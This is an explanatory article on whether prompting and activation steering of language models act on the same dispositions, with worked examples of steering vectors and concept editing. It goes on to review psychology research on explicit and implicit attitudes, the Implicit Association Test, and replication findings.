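# When prompting and activation steering disagree: do they reach the same dispositions in a language model?

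## What are prompting and activation steering, and what is a disposition?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People who want it to behave in a particular way, such as with less bias or in a warmer tone, can train it further for that purpose (fine-tuning), which changes its weights, the numbers set by training. They can also influence the model while it runs, without changing its weights. Prompting does this through the input text, where the user adds an instruction, a persona description or worked examples. Activation steering does it by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's intermediate calculations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies steering, alongside prompting and fine-tuning, as a way of adapting a model, and describes the changes steering makes as local and reversible.

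Prompting and steering often change behaviour in the same way, but sometimes an instruction fails where steering works, or a model's description of itself changes while its choices do not. These differences raise the question of whether the two methods act on the same underlying tendencies or on separate ones. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between explicit attitudes, which people report, and implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from how people perform on a task.

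Steering requires access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial services generally do not give users. Most experiments comparing the two methods therefore use open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (weights), which anyone can download. Their results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Within each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a second step processes each token's vector separately, and the model adds the results to the vector it already had. The vector for a token at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability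 for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in early steering experiments, has 48 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 1,600 numbers.

### How a prompt acts and how steering acts

A prompt also works by changing activations. The model computes activations for the added text as it does for any other text, and attention carries information from them into the activations of later tokens.

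In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this change. They had a model respond to a prompt that called for a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They then fed the model the same response after the original prompt, which did not call for the trait, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Because the response was identical in both runs, any difference had to come from the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

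Activation steering puts a fixed change in place of this uneven one. The experimenter chooses a layer, takes the activation v that the model has computed there, and replaces it with

v + m·d

where d is the steering vector and the multiplier m sets the strength. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered activation. A negative m pushes the other way. Most methods add the same m·d at every token of the response, or add it at one position only, so steering in its usual form does not reproduce the uneven pattern that Heyman and Vandeputte found.

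The effect of steering depends on the layer and the strength. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They found that steering typically took effect at one layer or a few and had no clear effect at the others. When the steering strength m grew too large, behaviour stopped tracking it. In at least one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at any layer. When steering fails, the cause may therefore be the layer, the strength or the vector, which complicates any comparison with a prompt.

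### Building a steering vector

To build d, the experimenter collects two sets of texts that contrast in one respect, runs both through the model and records the activations at the chosen layer, usually at the last token. The steering vector is the difference of means:

d = (mean activation on texts with the property) − (mean activation on texts without it)

Suppose each activation held two numbers instead of thousands. Two friendly texts give (4, 1) and (2, 3), with a mean of (3, 2). Two hostile texts give (1, 3) and (1, 1), with a mean of (1, 2). The difference between the means is d = (2, 0). If a new token has the activation (1, 5), steering with m = 1 changes the activation to (3, 5), and m = −1 changes it to (−1, 5). The second number, which is unrelated to friendliness in this example, stays at 5.

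The averaging matters here because the first text in each set differs from the other in more than friendliness. If the experimenter had used only those two texts, the vector would have been (4, 1) − (1, 3) = (3, −2), and using it would also have lowered the second number. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the number of contrast examples among the main differences between methods. Activation addition, the early version, uses a single pair of prompts, while contrastive activation addition, which many later experiments use, averages over many pairs.

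The best-known example using a single pair of prompts comes from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*. They ran the words "Love" and "Hate" through GPT-2-XL, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations while it continued the sentence "I hate you because". Without steering, the model produced an insult. With steering, it produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding the activations for only one prompt worked less well. In a more systematic test, they generated batches of 200 completions with a "weddings" vector. At the best layer, over 90% of the completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering.

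Nobody trained the model to work with vectors added to its activations, so it is not obvious that subtraction should produce a usable one. Turner and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model represents features of text as directions in activation space, and that a direction such as the one from hate to love stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis.

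### Concept editing

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount. Concept editing changes only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, and the size of the change depends on how large that part was. To measure that part, the experimenter scales d to length 1 to get u, then computes the projection v·u. In the example u is (1, 0), so the projection is the first number of the activation.

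Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe two forms. Erasure sets the projection to zero. Affine editing moves it to a chosen value b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They set b at the midpoint between the projections of the two group means. In the example, those projections are 3 and 1, so b is 2. The table shows the result of applying each operation to two tokens.

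| Starting activation | Adding d = (2, 0) | Erasure | Affine editing, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (3, 5) | (0, 5) | (2, 5) |
| (4, 1) | (6, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |

Addition keeps the gap of 3 between the tokens, while both edits close it. After an edit, this direction no longer gives later layers any information about which token was friendlier, so editing is the natural choice for neutralising a distinction, such as a job applicant's race.

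Karvonen and Marks preferred the affine form because some models, including Google's Gemma-3, could not give valid answers after erasure. This may be because erasure can push an activation to a value it seldom takes, as in the example, where zero lies outside the range between the two group means. The affine edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points when they applied it at every token and every layer of four open-weight models.

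An experimenter can also remove certain directions from the steering vector before adding it, to test whether the vector's effect depends on what it shares with them. Removing those directions from the model's own activations, at every layer and token, prevents the model from using them in any of its computation. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses both operations. The term "internal intervention" covers activation steering and concept editing.

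### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in certain ways across many situations. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) borrows its definition from personality psychology, where dispositions are the underlying tendencies that shape a person's responses in social contexts. Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, hold that to have a belief or desire is to have the right dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that a dispositionalist must consider all of an AI agent's behavioural dispositions to determine whether it has beliefs. Some versions of dispositionalism also include cognitive dispositions, so they consider thought as well as outward behaviour.

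One response is weak evidence for a disposition, because several tendencies can produce it. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treat each answer on a rating scale as the sum of the scale's midpoint, the trait the question targets, a response bias and noise. A response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the question's content.

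Suppose two models rate the statement "I worry about things" on a scale from 1 to 5, and both answer 4. The first has a disposition towards worry that raises its answer one point above the middle, and it has no response bias. The second has no disposition either way but tends to answer one point above the middle regardless of the statement. When they rate "I keep my cool", the first model answers 2 and the second answers 4 again.

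Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models, 46 of them open-weight, a 300-item personality inventory and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The correlation between average scores on the worry-type items and the cool-type items was −0.82 among people, as expected for a real trait, but +0.68 among models. Across the inventory's five traits, response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people. Five models answered every item with the same number. The ten proprietary models showed less bias than the open-weight ones, but still more than the average person.

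A prompt or steering vector that raises a model's score on "I worry about things" may have made the model more anxious in its answers generally, or it may have made the model agree with any statement. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to reverse some items, reword others and switch to different tasks. Choice tasks need similar controls, because if the risky option is always labeled B, a preference for the label B looks like a preference for risk.

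Models may still have dispositions. The figures from Meyer and colleagues describe differences between models on borrowed questionnaires, so a tendency that all models share would not appear in them. *EigenBench* (2025) tests what persists when the prompt changes. It gives five models five persona prompts each, such as "utilitarian" and "empathetic", and scores the 25 combinations on value alignment. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model for 21%, so some differences between the models persisted across personas.

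### When the two methods disagree

Prompting and an internal intervention disagree when both target the same behaviour and one of the following holds:

- (a) only one of them succeeds;
- (b) both succeed on one measure of the behaviour but not on another;
- (c) applied together, they pull in opposite directions.

In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, prompting and activation steering both limited bias in simple settings, but only steering did so in realistic ones. The researchers had models screen applicants under instructions not to discriminate, which worked in the simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants under the same instructions. Concept editing, a form of activation steering,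 brought the gap below 2.5 points in every setting they tried.

An example of (b) is an instruction and a steering vector that both lead a model to describe itself as cautious, when only the vector leads it to choose safer bets. The methods agree on self-report but disagree on choices. Self-report and behaviour can also differ without any steering. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* describes models that endorse thinking before acting yet often recommend impulsive actions, and *Narrative Landscape* (2026) cites work in which self-reported personality became more stable with no matching change in behaviour. Both methods can also shift the self-report while neither shifts the choices. This case belongs under (b) too, even though the methods agree, because it casts doubt on whether a single disposition lies behind both measures.

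Bigelow and colleagues deliberately made prompting and steering oppose each other in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 worked examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissistic one, while steering it away from that persona with a negative m. With this steering, the model needed more examples before it mostly gave the persona's answers. The experiment shows how much of one method offsets a given amount of the other. It doesn't show whether the methods act on one disposition or two, because their effects could offset each other in the model's answers either way.

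### Early claims for activation addition

In 2023 Turner and colleagues hypothesised that activation additions might let users affect "properties inaccessible to prompts". They argued that a token is either present in a prompt or absent, whereas the steering strength m can take any value. They suspected that prompts work by activating some of a model's goals more than others, and saw activation addition as a more general way to do this.

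They also tested whether a steering vector works like a hidden extra word. They recorded GPT-2-XL's activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 and added the difference at that layer, which appeared to make completions angrier. They then repeated the test using the difference between the two words' raw vectors, before any layer had processed them. Adding this difference at layer 20 made completions barely angrier, if at all, so most of the original effect came from the processing in the earlier layers. This is evidence against the extra-word explanation, but the experiment did not test a full instruction, which also passes through those layers.

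In a later, expanded version of the paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that activation additions "may elicit capabilities which prompting cannot", and supported the idea with a thought experiment about a model that learns to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. The model may contain the machinery for prose that is both eloquent and mathematical, yet there may be no prompt that makes it produce such prose, because the training texts never combined the two and the model accurately gives the combination a low probability. Steering might activate both sets of machinery at once. The argument depends on the model doing nothing except reproducing the distribution of its training text. GPT-2 came close to that, but most models in later comparisons were also trained to follow instructions. For them, the rarity of a combination in the training text is much weaker evidence that no prompt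 can elicit it.

Turner and colleagues did not demonstrate this kind of ability. They considered GPT-2-XL too weak for tests of reasoning, and in the later version of their paper they also steered Llama-3.1-8B but did not examine reasoning. They also acknowledged there that other methods were better at reducing toxic text and changing the sentiment of a review. As late as May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte wrote that activation steering methods struggle to outperform prompting.

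## What is the difference between explicit and implicit attitudes?

In psychology, an attitude is an evaluation of something as good or bad, whether a person, a social group or a habit such as smoking. People report their explicit attitudes when asked, while researchers infer implicit ones from indirect measures, such as tasks that involve sorting words at speed. Psychologists have studied gaps between what people report and how they respond for decades, and they still disagree about the cause.

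### Where the distinction came from

People asked about their attitudes, for instance toward another race, may not want to admit what they feel, or may not know. Memory research suggested a way around both problems. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) traces the distinction between explicit and implicit attitudes to studies in the 1980s, in which indirect tests revealed memories that people could not consciously recall. For example, someone who had seen a word earlier might complete a fragment of it more easily, without remembering having seen it.

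In 1995 the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji applied this idea to attitudes. They defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that lead people to feel, think or act favourably or unfavourably towards something. By this definition, experience leaves traces that affect people's behaviour but that they cannot correctly identify by looking inward. Greenwald and Banaji also called for ways to measure such attitudes in individuals. According to *Implicit association tests for all* (2026), the two main methods they saw were measuring reaction times and examining how people interpret ambiguous material.

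One reaction-time method, evaluative priming, already existed. A picture appears for a fraction of a second before a word that the participant has to classify as good or bad. If people classify "disaster" faster after a picture of a cigarette than after a neutral picture, the researcher infers that the cigarette brought a negative evaluation to mind. But psychologists disagreed about whether priming was sensitive enough to compare individuals.

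Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, proposed the Implicit Association Test (IAT) for that purpose. In their thought experiment, a person first says "hello" to every male face or name on a screen and "goodbye" to every female face or name, which is easy. The person then says "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. Most people would slow down on the second task because they already associate male names with male faces, so the size of the slowdown indicates the strength of the association. If the tasks involve racial groups and pleasant words instead, the slowdown indicates an attitude. *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences among the IAT, the IRAP* (2025) reports that, by October 2024, a search for the test's name in PsycInfo, a psychology research database, returned 3,795 peer-reviewed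 publications.

### The Implicit Association Test, block by block

The 1998 test had five steps. Participants practised sorting two categories, such as flowers and insects, then practised sorting pleasant and unpleasant words. Next, they did both tasks together with the same two keys. They then practised the first task with its keys swapped, and finally repeated the combined task with the swapped keys. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, describe the seven-block version that became standard, which splits each combined task into a practice block and a longer test block. The seven blocks for flowers and insects are as follows.

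| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Flowers | Insects |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | Flowers and pleasant words | Insects and unpleasant words |
| 5 | 20 | Insects | Flowers |
| 6 | 20 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words |
| 7 | 40 | Insects and pleasant words | Flowers and unpleasant words |

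On each trial, one word appears and the participant presses a key as quickly as possible. In the combined blocks, the words alternate between the two tasks, so "tulip" might come before "poison" and "wasp" before "happy". Participants never have to say whether they like insects. Half of them do the insect-and-pleasant pairing first, because people tend to be faster on whichever pairing they practise first. In the 1998 experiment with flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons, participants averaged 223 milliseconds slower on the harder pairing when the easy one came first, and 129 milliseconds slower when it came second.

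The original scoring method dropped the first two trials of each block, counted any time below 300 milliseconds as 300 and any time above 3,000 as 3,000, and took logarithms. The score was the difference between the averages for the two pairings. In 2003 Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji compared many alternatives using data from a public website, and recommended a new score called D:

1. Delete any trial longer than 10 seconds, and exclude anyone who answered more than 10% of trials in under 300 milliseconds.
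2. Replace the time for each wrong answer with the average time for correct answers in that block plus 600 milliseconds.
3. Average the times within each of the four combined blocks, and subtract block 3 from block 6 and block 4 from block 7.
4. Divide each difference by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the person's times across the two blocks it compares, then average the two results.

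As a formula, with M for a block's average time and S for the standard deviation across a pair of blocks, this is:

D = ½ × [(M₆ − M₃)/S₃,₆ + (M₇ − M₄)/S₄,₇]

Suppose someone averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 1,000 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 400. The first part is 200/400 = 0.5. If the averages in blocks 4 and 7 are 700 and 910, with a standard deviation of 300, the second part is 210/300 = 0.7. D is their average, 0.6.

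The division corrects for general slowness. If a second person makes no errors and takes twice as long as the first on every trial, the differences double to 400 and 420 milliseconds, but the standard deviations double too, so D is still 0.6. In the website data, the correlation between IAT scores and average response time was 0.16 under the original scoring and close to zero under the new one.

Researchers usually read a D of zero as no preference, although critics dispute which score means no preference. The score is also relative, so a D of 0.6 could come from someone who loves flowers and is indifferent to insects, or from someone who is indifferent to flowers and hates insects.

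### What the first experiments found

The IAT and the questionnaires agreed for flowers and insects. The 32 students in the experiment reported liking flowers more, and they responded about 167 milliseconds faster on average when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did.

The results for race were different. In the 1998 paper, Greenwald and colleagues also tested 26 White students with names that Americans tend to recognise as Black or White. The students were on average 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. On one questionnaire, 19 of the 26 reported either no racial preference or a preference for Black people, yet 18 of those 19 showed a preference for White people on the IAT. The questionnaires correlated with one another at 0.50 on average, but with the IAT at only 0.14.

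Greenwald and colleagues took the low correlations as a sign that the two kinds of test measured different things. But the gap between the results also depended on the topic. The average preference on the questionnaires fell from 1.68 standard deviations for the neutral categories to 0.30 for race, while on the IAT it fell only from 1.50 to 1.13. They suggested that people adjust their questionnaire answers on sensitive topics, perhaps to preserve their self-image, since the answers were anonymous. If so, the students could have just one attitude towards race and report it inaccurately. Familiarity could also explain the IAT result, because the students may have known the White names better and people tend to like what is familiar.

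### Five theories of what happens when someone changes their mind

The theories psychologists built on such results differ in what they predict when someone receives a reason to change an attitude. Suppose a woman has disliked a neighbour for years because he never answers when she says hello. Then a friend tells her the neighbour is deaf. She believes it and now says, when asked, that she likes him. The table shows what each theory predicts for an indirect measure of her attitude.

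| Theory | Indirect measure just after the news | What would change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Dual attitudes | Still dislike | Long experience, as with a habit |
| MODE | Still dislike | New learning about the neighbour that changes her one stored attitude |
| Associative-propositional | Dislike if she only rejects the old belief, liking if she dwells on a new one | New pairings or new thoughts |
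| Two learning systems | Still dislike | Many pleasant encounters |
| Propositional | Liking, if the new belief comes to mind automatically | Making the new belief easier to recall |

Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler proposed the dual attitudes model in 2000. They argued that a new attitude can override an old one without erasing it, so the woman ends up with two. Her old dislike comes to mind automatically, but retrieving the new liking takes mental capacity. The model therefore predicts that she may even say she dislikes the neighbour if someone asks her about him while she is tired or distracted.

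Russell Fazio's MODE model, first proposed in 1990, needs only one stored attitude. MODE stands for "Motivation and Opportunity as Determinants" of the relation between attitudes and behaviour (Olson and Fazio, 2009). In *The MODE model*, Fazio and Olson (2013) distinguish spontaneous from deliberate behaviour. When the woman meets her neighbour, her attitude comes to mind automatically and guides what she does, unless she has both the motivation to act differently and the opportunity, meaning enough time and mental resources. The news about his deafness gives her a motive to be fair. She can greet him warmly if she sees him coming, but if he surprises her on the stairs, she may be curt before she has time to correct herself. Filling in a questionnaire is also behaviour, and it usually leaves plenty of time for correction.

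The dual attitudes and MODE models thus predict much the same behaviour: a friendly written answer and an unfriendly reaction under pressure. But they explain the friendly answer differently. In the dual attitudes model the woman retrieves a second evaluation from memory, while in the MODE model she has only one evaluation and corrects for it.

In 2006 Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen proposed the associative-propositional evaluation model, which focuses on how two processes interact. The associative process activates whatever the woman's memory links with the neighbour, whether or not she believes it, and this produces a gut feeling. In the propositional process, she turns the feeling into a statement, such as "I dislike him", and checks whether it is consistent with her other beliefs. She reports the statement if it is consistent, but otherwise she may reject it and report something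 else.

The news affects her gut feeling differently depending on how she thinks about it. If she only tells herself that he is not rude, her explicit attitude changes, but her implicit attitude may not, because she still activates the link between him and rudeness. If she thinks instead about how much effort he puts into following a conversation, she activates favourable associations, and both attitudes can change. A change in her associations will also change the attitude she reports, unless she rejects the new feeling.

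Smith and De Houwer (2015), in *Hooked on a feeling*, describe two ways an association-based evaluation could change. Repeated experience can alter the associations themselves, or a different context can change which of them become active. As an example of the second, they cite work in which people showed less implicit race bias after seeing Black and White faces in a church than after seeing them on a graffiti-covered street corner.

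Robert Rydell and Allen McConnell attribute the difference to how people learn. In their theory, one system learns quickly from language and reasoning and produces explicit attitudes, while another slowly accumulates pairings between things and evaluations and produces implicit ones. The friend's single sentence is enough to change the woman's explicit attitude, but it has very little effect on her implicit attitude, which should improve gradually as pleasant encounters add up, however good the friend's evidence is.

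Rydell and colleagues tested this idea in *Of Two Minds* (2006). They gave participants written information about a person's behaviour and flashed positive or negative words too briefly for participants to notice. Explicit attitudes followed the written information and implicit attitudes followed the flashed words, so participants formed conflicting attitudes when the two conflicted.

Jan De Houwer holds that implicit attitudes, like explicit ones, rest on propositions rather than associations. An association links two ideas without specifying how they are related, so "aspirin relieves headaches" and "aspirin causes headaches" would leave the same link between aspirin and headaches. A proposition specifies the relation, and can be true or false. De Houwer calls an evaluation implicit when a person makes it automatically, for example quickly and without intending to. On this view, one convincing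 sentence can change both explicit and implicit attitudes. If the woman still shows dislike on an indirect measure, the likely reason is that her old belief, "he ignores me", comes to mind before the new one.

On the propositional view, it also matters whether the woman believes what she hears. If someone simply ordered her to like the neighbour, she would have a reason to say something different, but no new information about him. Her implicit evaluation should then stay the same, unless she takes the order as a sign that he deserves to be liked.

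Experiments with invented groups give De Houwer's view some support. Smith and De Houwer cite studies in which people formed more positive implicit evaluations of a fictitious group after just reading that it had better traits than another. Because the groups were invented, the message had no earlier associations to activate. But undoing such an evaluation may be harder than creating it. In *Easier Done Than Undone* (2006), Gregg, Seibt and Banaji produced automatic preferences for an imagined group just by asking people to suppose something about it. Those preferences were harder to reverse than the ones people reported.

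### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse

Three of the five theories predict the same result for the woman, continued dislike on an indirect measure, and the other two allow it. Finding that result would not show how many attitudes she has. The word "implicit" makes this easy to miss, because psychologists use it in connection with three separate distinctions:

- Direct and indirect measures differ in whether the test asks for the evaluation.
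- Automatic and controlled processes differ in whether a response happens quickly and without intention, or takes deliberate effort.
- One stored attitude or two is a difference in what a person's memory contains.

In their 2021 guidance, Greenwald and colleagues recommend using "implicit" only for indirect measures. They argue that researchers can easily agree on whether a test asks for an evaluation, but not on how automatic a response is. De Houwer and others prefer to use "implicit" to mean "automatic". The choice matters because a direct report can be largely automatic, as when someone blurts out "I hate spiders". A response on an indirect measure can also be controlled, for example when someone deliberately slows down in certain blocks of the IAT to hide a preference.

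A difference between direct and indirect measures also doesn't imply two stored attitudes. Suppose Anna and Ben each have one stored attitude towards some group, of −2 on a scale from −5 to 5. A perfect indirect measure would give −2 for both. On a questionnaire, Ben reports −2. Anna wants to be fair and has time to think, so she adds 2 and reports 0. Her scores look like those of the students who reported no racial preference but showed one on the IAT, but she has only one attitude. In a large group of people who correct their answers by different amounts, the two measures would correlate weakly even if each person had only one attitude.

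Greenwald and Nosek (2008), in *Attitudinal Dissociation*, show that the correlation between IAT scores and self-reports can vary widely between topics. It was only 0.16 among 10,653 people who took a test about young and old faces, but 0.73 among 8,529 people who took one about George W. Bush and John Kerry, the candidates in the 2004 US presidential election. If indirect measures always draw on a separate store of attitudes, the high correlation for the candidates needs a further explanation, such as the same experiences having shaped both stores. A single store could still produce the low correlation for age if, for example, people corrected their self-reports.

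Greenwald and Nosek conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish whether explicit and implicit attitudes are distinct. Ice, water and steam behave very differently, but all three consist of the same molecule. Conversely, a person might predict a sibling's IAT score accurately, so that the prediction and the score correlate strongly even though they depend on knowledge in different brains.

Indirect measures can also disagree with each other. Smith and De Houwer gave 220 smokers an anti-smoking message that appealed either to feelings or to reasoning, and then measured their attitudes with a version of the IAT, a direct question, and the Affect Misattribution Procedure. In the last of these, a picture appears for a tenth of a second and the participant then rates how pleasant an unfamiliar Chinese character looks. People tend to rate the character higher after a picture they like.

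The emotional message produced more negative evaluations of smoking than the reasoned one on the Affect Misattribution Procedure, but not on the IAT or the direct question. The two indirect measures correlated with each other at only 0.21, the same as each did with self-report. Noise in the tests probably explains some of this, since scores from one half of each indirect measure's trials did not agree closely with scores from the other half. But if every disagreement between measures revealed another stored attitude, these smokers would have three attitudes towards smoking, one for each test.

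## Which findings about implicit attitudes have held up?

If separate systems learn explicit and implicit attitudes, an experimenter should be able to teach someone opposite attitudes toward the same person at the same time. In *Of Two Minds*, Rydell and colleagues reported doing this with written descriptions and flashed words, which led participants to rate a stranger positively but show a dislike of him on the IAT.

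The result is hard to explain with a single attitude. People have little reason to hide a dislike of an invented stranger, whereas the White students who reported no racial preference in 1998 may have been correcting their answers. Heycke, Haaf and Stahl (2018) note that psychologists have counted the experiment among the strongest evidence for dual-process theories, which trace implicit and explicit attitudes to different kinds of mental process.

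### Can people learn two attitudes at once?

Heycke, Haaf and Stahl repeated the experiment twice as registered replications, in which researchers commit to a method and an analysis before they collect data. The implicit measures did not follow the flashed words in either study. The first study used different target words from the original experiment, which the team learned only afterwards. They also noticed that some of the flashed words had appeared in the original descriptions of the man's behaviour, where participants could read them, and they reworded the descriptions to remove the overlap. One study ended with only 51 complete data sets, so it could have missed a small effect.

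A larger registered replication, also titled *Of Two Minds*, tested 593 people in four countries and three languages. The words stayed on screen for 13 to 27 milliseconds. Trying several durations was useful because a word shown too briefly might have no effect, while participants might read one shown for too long. The researchers again found strong evidence against the split between ratings and IAT scores, and they called the 2006 effect "replicably non-replicable".

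These failures remove the most direct evidence that people have two attitudes towards the same person, though they don't prove that people have only one. They also weaken the claim that pairings people never notice shape their implicit attitudes.

Olson and Fazio's 2001 experiment, another well-known study of unnoticed pairings, has held up slightly better. In its "surveillance task", participants watch a stream of pictures and words and press a key whenever a target appears. Among the items they can ignore, one unfamiliar cartoon character always appears beside something pleasant and another beside something unpleasant. If people later prefer the first character without knowing about the pairings, they seem to have acquired an attitude without awareness.

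*Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (Moran, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories, including Olson's. Participants saw 430 trials of 1.5 seconds each, with 20 pairings for each of two Pokémon. The 23 earlier studies had found an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations. After adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, Moran and colleagues put that effect at 0.07, which they could not distinguish from zero.

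In the new data, participants classed as unaware showed a small preference for the Pokémon with the pleasant companions under the original criterion, but not under three other criteria. Moran and colleagues suspect that the original criterion counted some people as unaware who had noticed the pairings. But all four criteria relied on questions asked after the task, so they may have missed people who noticed a pairing and then forgot it.

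### How quickly do implicit attitudes change?

The theory of two learning systems also predicts that implicit attitudes change slowly, and early experiments supported this prediction. Rydell (2006) reported that explicit attitudes changed after a small amount of information that contradicted them, while implicit attitudes changed gradually and linearly as the contrary information accumulated.

Later work found much faster change. In Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson's *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (2015), participants formed a negative impression of a man after reading that he had broken into his neighbours' houses. When they then learned that the houses were on fire and he had gone in to rescue children, their implicit evaluations of him reversed completely, and were still reversed three days later. Across seven experiments, the reversal occurred only when participants had some mental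 capacity to spare and the new fact gave them a reason to reinterpret what they already knew.

This case is much like that of the woman who learns that her neighbour is deaf. A theory in which implicit attitudes change only through repeated pairings cannot easily explain the result, while De Houwer's propositional theory predicts it. But implicit attitudes do not always reverse quickly. Gregg and colleagues had found that automatic preferences for an imagined group were harder to reverse than reported ones.

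A related claim is that implicit attitudes are insensitive to logic. If they consist of bare associations, "not bad" should activate "bad" and leave a negative impression. *A Patchier Picture Still* cites studies that found this insensitivity to negation, at least in people without special training, but also an experiment by Armstrong and Dienes that suggests otherwise. Participants were not conscious of the instructions they were given, which were to pick or not to pick a word, but they followed even the negative ones more often than chance. This is only indirect evidence about attitudes, because choosing a word is not the same as evaluating a person.

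Mann and Ferguson studied new attitudes towards an invented man. Attitudes towards racial groups, which people have had years to form, have proved harder to change for long. Lai and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, tested nine brief interventions on 6,321 people in two studies. All nine immediately lowered participants' scores on a test of implicit preference for White people, but none had an effect when participants retook it several hours to several days later. One of the nine was a sham, so a lower score need not mean that an attitude has changed.

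### Does behaviour change when the scores change?

Much of the practical interest in implicit attitudes comes from the hope that changing them will change behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) tested this by combining 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Because the studies had compared many different procedures, it used network meta-analysis, which can estimate how procedure A compares with C when one study compares A with B and another compares B with C.

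"A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures" found that implicit scores can be changed, though often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Procedures that linked concepts together, gave people a goal or taxed their mental resources had the largest effects, while those that used threats, moods or affirmations had the smallest. Statistical checks suggested that the effects could be inflated. Self-reports changed less than implicit scores did, and less consistently, and behaviour hardly changed at all.

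Forscher and colleagues also tested for mediation, which here means whether a procedure changes behaviour by changing implicit scores. Suppose a training course lowers IAT scores and participants then sit closer to a Black stranger. If the lower scores explain the change in seating, the two changes should go together. In the combined data, changes in implicit scores did not explain changes in behaviour or self-reports.

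This may mean that implicit attitudes have little influence on behaviour, or that many procedures changed how people performed on the test without changing their attitudes. As an extreme example of the second possibility, Forscher and colleagues mention studies that told people to fake their results. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* (Sherman and Klein, 2021) traces much of the field's confusion to assumptions about how measures, attitudes and mental processes are related. If a score reflects several processes, researchers can't tell from a change in the score alone which of them changed.

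Most of the 492 studies used brief interventions, and their participants were mainly university students, which also limits the conclusion. Lai said in Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* that the data could not yet separate the possible explanations. Longer programmes might still change both attitudes and behaviour, but these studies give little reason to expect that from a single session.

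### How much does one person's score reveal?

A test of a lasting attitude should give similar results when the same person takes it twice. Researchers check this with retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* (Roy, Hehman and Axt, 2023) describes a study in which participants took a race IAT twice, two months apart. Their scores correlated at 0.44, compared with 0.88 for self-reported racial preferences.

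The critical blog post *defund implicit bias research* (Replication Index, 2020) cites lower correlations between repeated tests, with 0.4 for tests taken within a few hours and, in data from Lai and colleagues, 0.22 to 0.30 over a few days. It also cites work that followed people for several years and found that the reliable part of their scores was highly stable. So the IAT seems to measure something lasting, though with a lot of noise.

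How much the noise matters for one person can be calculated. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, give the usual formula for the standard error of measurement, where SD is the standard deviation of scores across people and r is the retest reliability:

standard error = SD × √(1 − r)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the SD is 0.4, the IAT's reliability of 0.44 gives a standard error of 0.30, so the interval extends 0.59 in each direction. A person who scores 0.35 could have a usual score anywhere from −0.24 to 0.94. With the same SD and a reliability of 0.88, the interval would extend only 0.27 in each direction.

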